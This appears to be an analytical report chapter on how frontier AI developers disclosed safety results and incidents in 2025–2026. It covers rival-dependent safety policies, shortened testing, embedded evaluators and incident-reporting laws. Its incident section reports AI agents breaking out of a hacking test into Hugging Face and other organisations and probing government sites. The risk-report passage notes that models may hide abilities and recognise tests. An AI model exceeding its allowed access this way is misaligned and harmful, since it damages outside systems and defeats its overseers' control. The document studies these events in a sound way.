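Developers who compete for customers may do nearly the opposite of this compromise if nobody stops them, because impressive capability results attract buyers and investors while poor safeguard results drive them away. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will encourage secrecy and make public debate about the risks harder, but companies with something to sell are unlikely to be equally secretive about everything. Competition could instead push them toward the compromise if customers insisted on proof of safety or courts held developers liable for harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability and the benefits of reliable systems among the reasons competition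 doesn't always reduce safety. A bank buying a model to handle its customers' accounts would have good reason to ask for the safeguard results, but much less reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

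## What did AI developers disclose as competition and incidents mounted in 2025 and 2026?

A bank that asks for safeguard results also needs to know that the developer will keep those safeguards in place. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy that allows them to do less if their rivals do less.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards they need. A model that reaches the "High" level, for instance in biology or hacking, must have adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" level must have them during development. But OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

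OpenAI attached four conditions to any adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 malicious requests, and a new competitor's stop only 50. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards to stop only 90, attackers would still do better with the competitor, so OpenAI could argue that it had added little to the danger. A third developer could argue the same, and the weakest developer would set the standard for everyone. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

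Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has been looser since February 2025. The company presents the framework's protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that its own adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026 with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and added an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. The table uses the wording of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8. The commitments apply once Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress.

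| Anthropic's competitors | What Anthropic has committed to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, can contain the risk | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
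| At least one is close and can't show that it has contained the risk | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic has therefore not promised to slow down in a close race against a careless competitor, the situation in which the race models suggest developers are most tempted to cut precautions. It argues that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is right.

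The commitments also weaken when competitors are secretive. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to be sure. A developer that publishes nothing about its safeguards can therefore release Anthropic from a promise, even if those safeguards are excellent.

### Is bad news easier to admit when nothing follows from it?

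The old policy had a different weakness. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, one reason for the change was that declaring a model dangerous would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to do so. Judge made a similar point about bank regulators, who hesitate to reveal bad news they can't contain.

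Anthropic's own statements show how much room for judgment it had. On February 10, two weeks before the new policy, it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the old threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

Deciding whether the new threshold has been met also takes a lot of judgment. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of progress. If computing power and better algorithms each make development three times as effective in a year, progress is ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, making progress 81-fold. In July Anthropic specified that AI has to speed up progress overall, so the threshold isn't met if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere and progress stays ninefold.

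A bank supervisor that redefined its pass mark as banks approached it would appear to be protecting them, but in November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the disclosures. A first amendment to the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. A second, filed on November 10, reported that it had done so, based on what Anthropic expected from future models. The report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, concluded that that model had not reached the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

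This fits the idea that companies publish bad news more readily when it harms them less, but the share sale explains it equally well. A company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus can face lawsuits from investors, and Anthropic had never faced that threat before. Its models had also improved a great deal since February.

The declaration didn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic would have had to delay only if it also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that all such competitors could contain the risk and had better protections than its own. In November 2026 it would have been hard to show that OpenAI was far behind, and evidence about competitors' protections depends on what they reveal.

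Disclosure requirements made it harder for Anthropic to keep its reasoning private. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with some passages removed. If a report covers a highly capable model and the cuts would prevent outsiders from judging its conclusions, at least one independent reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish comments on it. If Anthropic admits that AI poses a high risk across the industry and defends its own models partly by pointing to other developers, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. Its board and a separate trust must then approve the report.

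These duties don't depend on what competitors do, and they grow as the models become more dangerous. That makes them one of the few written examples of state-dependent disclosure at an AI developer. The July revision also requires Anthropic to describe in general terms everything it cuts from the public version. But Anthropic now shares the full text with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, so fewer employees can check what the public isn't shown.

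### Less time for tests and late reports

Readers learn little from disclosed test results if the tests were rushed. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, down from several months in the past. Testers had six months with GPT-4, an earlier model, and one of them recalled that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The Decoder noted the reports of shorter reviews when OpenAI updated its framework a few days later.

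In its framework update, OpenAI described a growing set of automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases, alongside slower "deep dives" by experts. Automated tests can repeat in hours what used to take people weeks, but they mostly detect dangers that somebody has already thought of, so they would probably miss an ability that takes two months to discover the first time.

Developers normally publish a safety report, called a model card or system card, with each major model. In 2025 some reports came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14 without a system card, and told TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. The next day OpenAI promised to continue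 publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". A developer can keep that promise and still publish less if it can decide which models count as frontier models.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025. In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

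Part of that drop comes from changes to the index, because the researchers revised their questions in 2025 and added companies. The scores also cover much more than safety. The researchers found companies most secretive about training data, computing power and how people use their models. Competitors could use the first two to catch up, so the pattern fits the idea that developers in a close race hide what would help a rival. It doesn't show that they hid more of their safety results.

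### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves. The agents broke out of the test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Several more disclosures followed over the next two months.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned | Who disclosed it |
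|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | July 20 | July 16 for the attack, later in July for OpenAI's role | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Claude models break into three organisations | During tests going back to April | By July 30 | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Claude model breaks into a fourth organisation's systems | During an outside partner's test | By early September | Early September | Anthropic |
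| OpenAI agents probe American government sites, including a Medicare portal | Summer | August | By September 25 | OpenAI, which told the government on September 10 |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report and from Fortune's coverage in August. Anadolu Agency reported the timing of the first three Claude incidents, and Reuters reported the timing of the fourth. The Associated Press reported the timing for the government sites. Google also confirmed an incident, but only after the press had reported it.

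OpenAI could not have told the public about the Hugging Face attack on July 16, because it didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. It found out a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim had gone public. Theories of bank disclosure assume that the supervisor knows which banks are weak and has to decide whether to name them, but an AI developer may first have to discover what its own models have done. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The system uses about 20 percent extra computing, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

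The Medicare case is a clearer example of delay. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on September 10, at least ten days later and perhaps as many as forty. The public learned about two weeks after that. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to work out what had happened and let the government secure its sites. That is a good reason to tell a system's owner before the public, but a weaker reason for the delay in telling the government.

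Anthropic's July disclosure came soon after OpenAI's. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that Anthropic found evidence of the breaches after OpenAI had gone public. This resembles the unravelling described by Bouvard and colleagues, in which one supervisor's good news makes everyone else's silence look bad. OpenAI's news was bad, but it had a similar effect, because customers could now ask whether Claude had done the same thing and would have taken silence as a yes.

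After disclosing an incident, a developer still has to explain it. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents came from a badly configured test and were not evidence of misaligned goals, meaning aims the developer didn't intend. It later walked this back, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Much like a generous assumption in a stress test, the letter made the facts look less serious without changing them.

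OpenAI let outsiders examine its largest incident. On August 26 it published its report on the Hugging Face incident, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, published their own. Anthropic published its regular *Risk Report* (2026) the same month. The report lists limitations, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognize when they are being tested more often, than Anthropic believes.

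OpenAI also published an alarming result about an unreleased model. On August 7, it announced it was pausing internal work on the model, Astra, until that work met stricter security controls, because Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

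In the race models, news like this could push competitors to go faster. But OpenAI announced the pause along with the result, so competitors also learned that it had slowed down.

Outsiders had less success finding out who was doing the safety work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI insisted that the team still existed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), but nobody outside the company could easily check.

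### Did the bad news cause a run?

Investors continued to back AI developers after these disclosures. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of roughly $1.7 trillion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. By then it had disclosed four break-ins and declared that it had met its own threshold for dangerous research automation. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) reports that its valuation had more than quintupled in nine months.

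This weakens the argument that developers must hide bad results to keep their funding, at least while the industry is booming. It's much less reassuring about safety, because investors in an AI developer, unlike creditors of a weak bank, can make money even if a model harms outsiders. They may also take evidence of dangerous abilities as a sign that the product is powerful.

The disclosures also don't show whether developers became more open as the pressure grew. Suppose developers had five serious incidents in 2025 and disclosed four, then had 20 in 2026 and disclosed eight. Disclosures would double even though the share of incidents disclosed fell from 80 to 40 percent. Only the developers could know the real totals, and even they may not, since Anthropic's breaches went back to April and came out at the end of July.

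Competition, incidents, the models' abilities and the developers' monitoring all increased over the same months, and any of these could have changed how much the developers published. There is no clean comparison like the one between New York's two bank regulators in 1933, because OpenAI and Anthropic had different incidents, discovered them in different ways and were each watching what the other did.

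### Outside evaluators with a desk at the company

A developer that chooses what to publish after each incident is tempted to delay bad news, like a bank supervisor that promised to name weak banks but would now rather wait. Letting an outsider see the bad news as it arrives could prevent such delays.

Anthropic committed to this in September 2026. On October 15, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined cuts, and METR can publicly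 object to a cut without revealing the removed material.

Other evaluators get less.

| Level of access | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Their own findings, with cuts they can dispute publicly |
| Third | Almost what an employee can see | Much the same as at the second level |

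In October METR was the only evaluator at the highest level. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, was at the lowest level and was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

SecureBio's position gives readers the least assurance. If Anthropic has to approve a review before publication, the public learns less from a favourable one, because Anthropic might have blocked an unfavourable one. Suppose half of all reviews were critical and Anthropic blocked half of those. Two-thirds of the published reviews would then be favourable, and nobody outside could tell how many had been blocked.

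The terms were hard to negotiate. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The previous section's compromise, which gives detailed results to an evaluator but not to competitors, runs into the same problem, because information that would help a competitor is often what a reader needs to judge the risk.

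Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thought the comparison worked against Anthropic, since large banks get teams of examiners and procedures refined over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. A larger difference is that Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement, while bank examiners work for the government and can stay even when the bank wants them to leave.

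Anthropic wants evaluators who own no shares in it, but its partnership with the consulting firm Accenture shows that evaluators can have many other ties to the company. The Korea Times reports that the two companies plan to put in at least $1 billion each to expand independent testing of AI, and Accenture's AI business is also one of Anthropic's evaluators. Accenture is large enough to survive a quarrel with Anthropic, but it could lose much more from one than METR could.

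In October, METR questioned the methods in an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi. It also reported that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research, as IBTimes UK noted in November. That finding is useful to the public, but capability results like it could also encourage a competitor to hurry.

OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment. By December, however, thezvi judged in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company was giving evaluators everything that "employee-like access" had implied. He attributed this mostly to the cost and inconvenience of protecting trade secrets, which even well-meaning companies face.

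The White House encouraged others to follow. On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. NDTV Profit reported that month that the accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment, just as the supervisor in Pereira's model risks its reputation by inflating a total.

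Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since called for the law to require embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that legislation also require risk assessments, testing and audits, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. thezvi supports the risk assessments but doubts that a law could specify a report that an unwilling company couldn't game. Another proposal, carried by The Korea Times, is to copy the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes managers of listed American companies assess their own financial controls and, in many cases, have an independent auditor check them. The AI version would cover the controls meant to keep agents in check.

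### What do developers have to report by law?

State law already requires some reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. Illinois has also adopted reporting duties.

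In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets the deadline for a first report at two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

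The Medicare case shows how much the choice of deadline matters. OpenAI told the government about the incident on September 10. Under a 15-day deadline, that would have been on time only if OpenAI had learned of the incident on August 26 or later. Under a five-day or 72-hour deadline, it would have been late no matter when in August OpenAI found out.

But a deadline applies only to incidents that the law covers. California's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks, and models that deceive their developers in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If a model breaks into a company's computers during a test and injures nobody, the incident may fall outside that definition. The deadline is also counted from when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring can report it long after it happened without breaking the law.

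OpenAI and Anthropic have both written documents to satisfy these laws, separate from their own safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company's Preparedness Framework may go beyond what the law requires and may define catastrophic risk differently. Keeping the two apart lets a company hold itself to a higher standard than the legal one, but a court can enforce only the lower standard. Nathan Calvin, in a list of criticisms reproduced by thezvi, complains that Anthropic's legal document contains no binding rules on models used inside the company. The model that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased OpenAI model.

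These laws set the same deadlines in quiet years and bad ones, so a report doesn't reveal how worried the developer is. California keeps individual incident reports confidential and is due to publish an anonymous summary each year from 2027. If the first summary counts 12 incidents of a kind that developers had publicly disclosed only five times, the public will learn that seven went undisclosed, but not which developers they involved.
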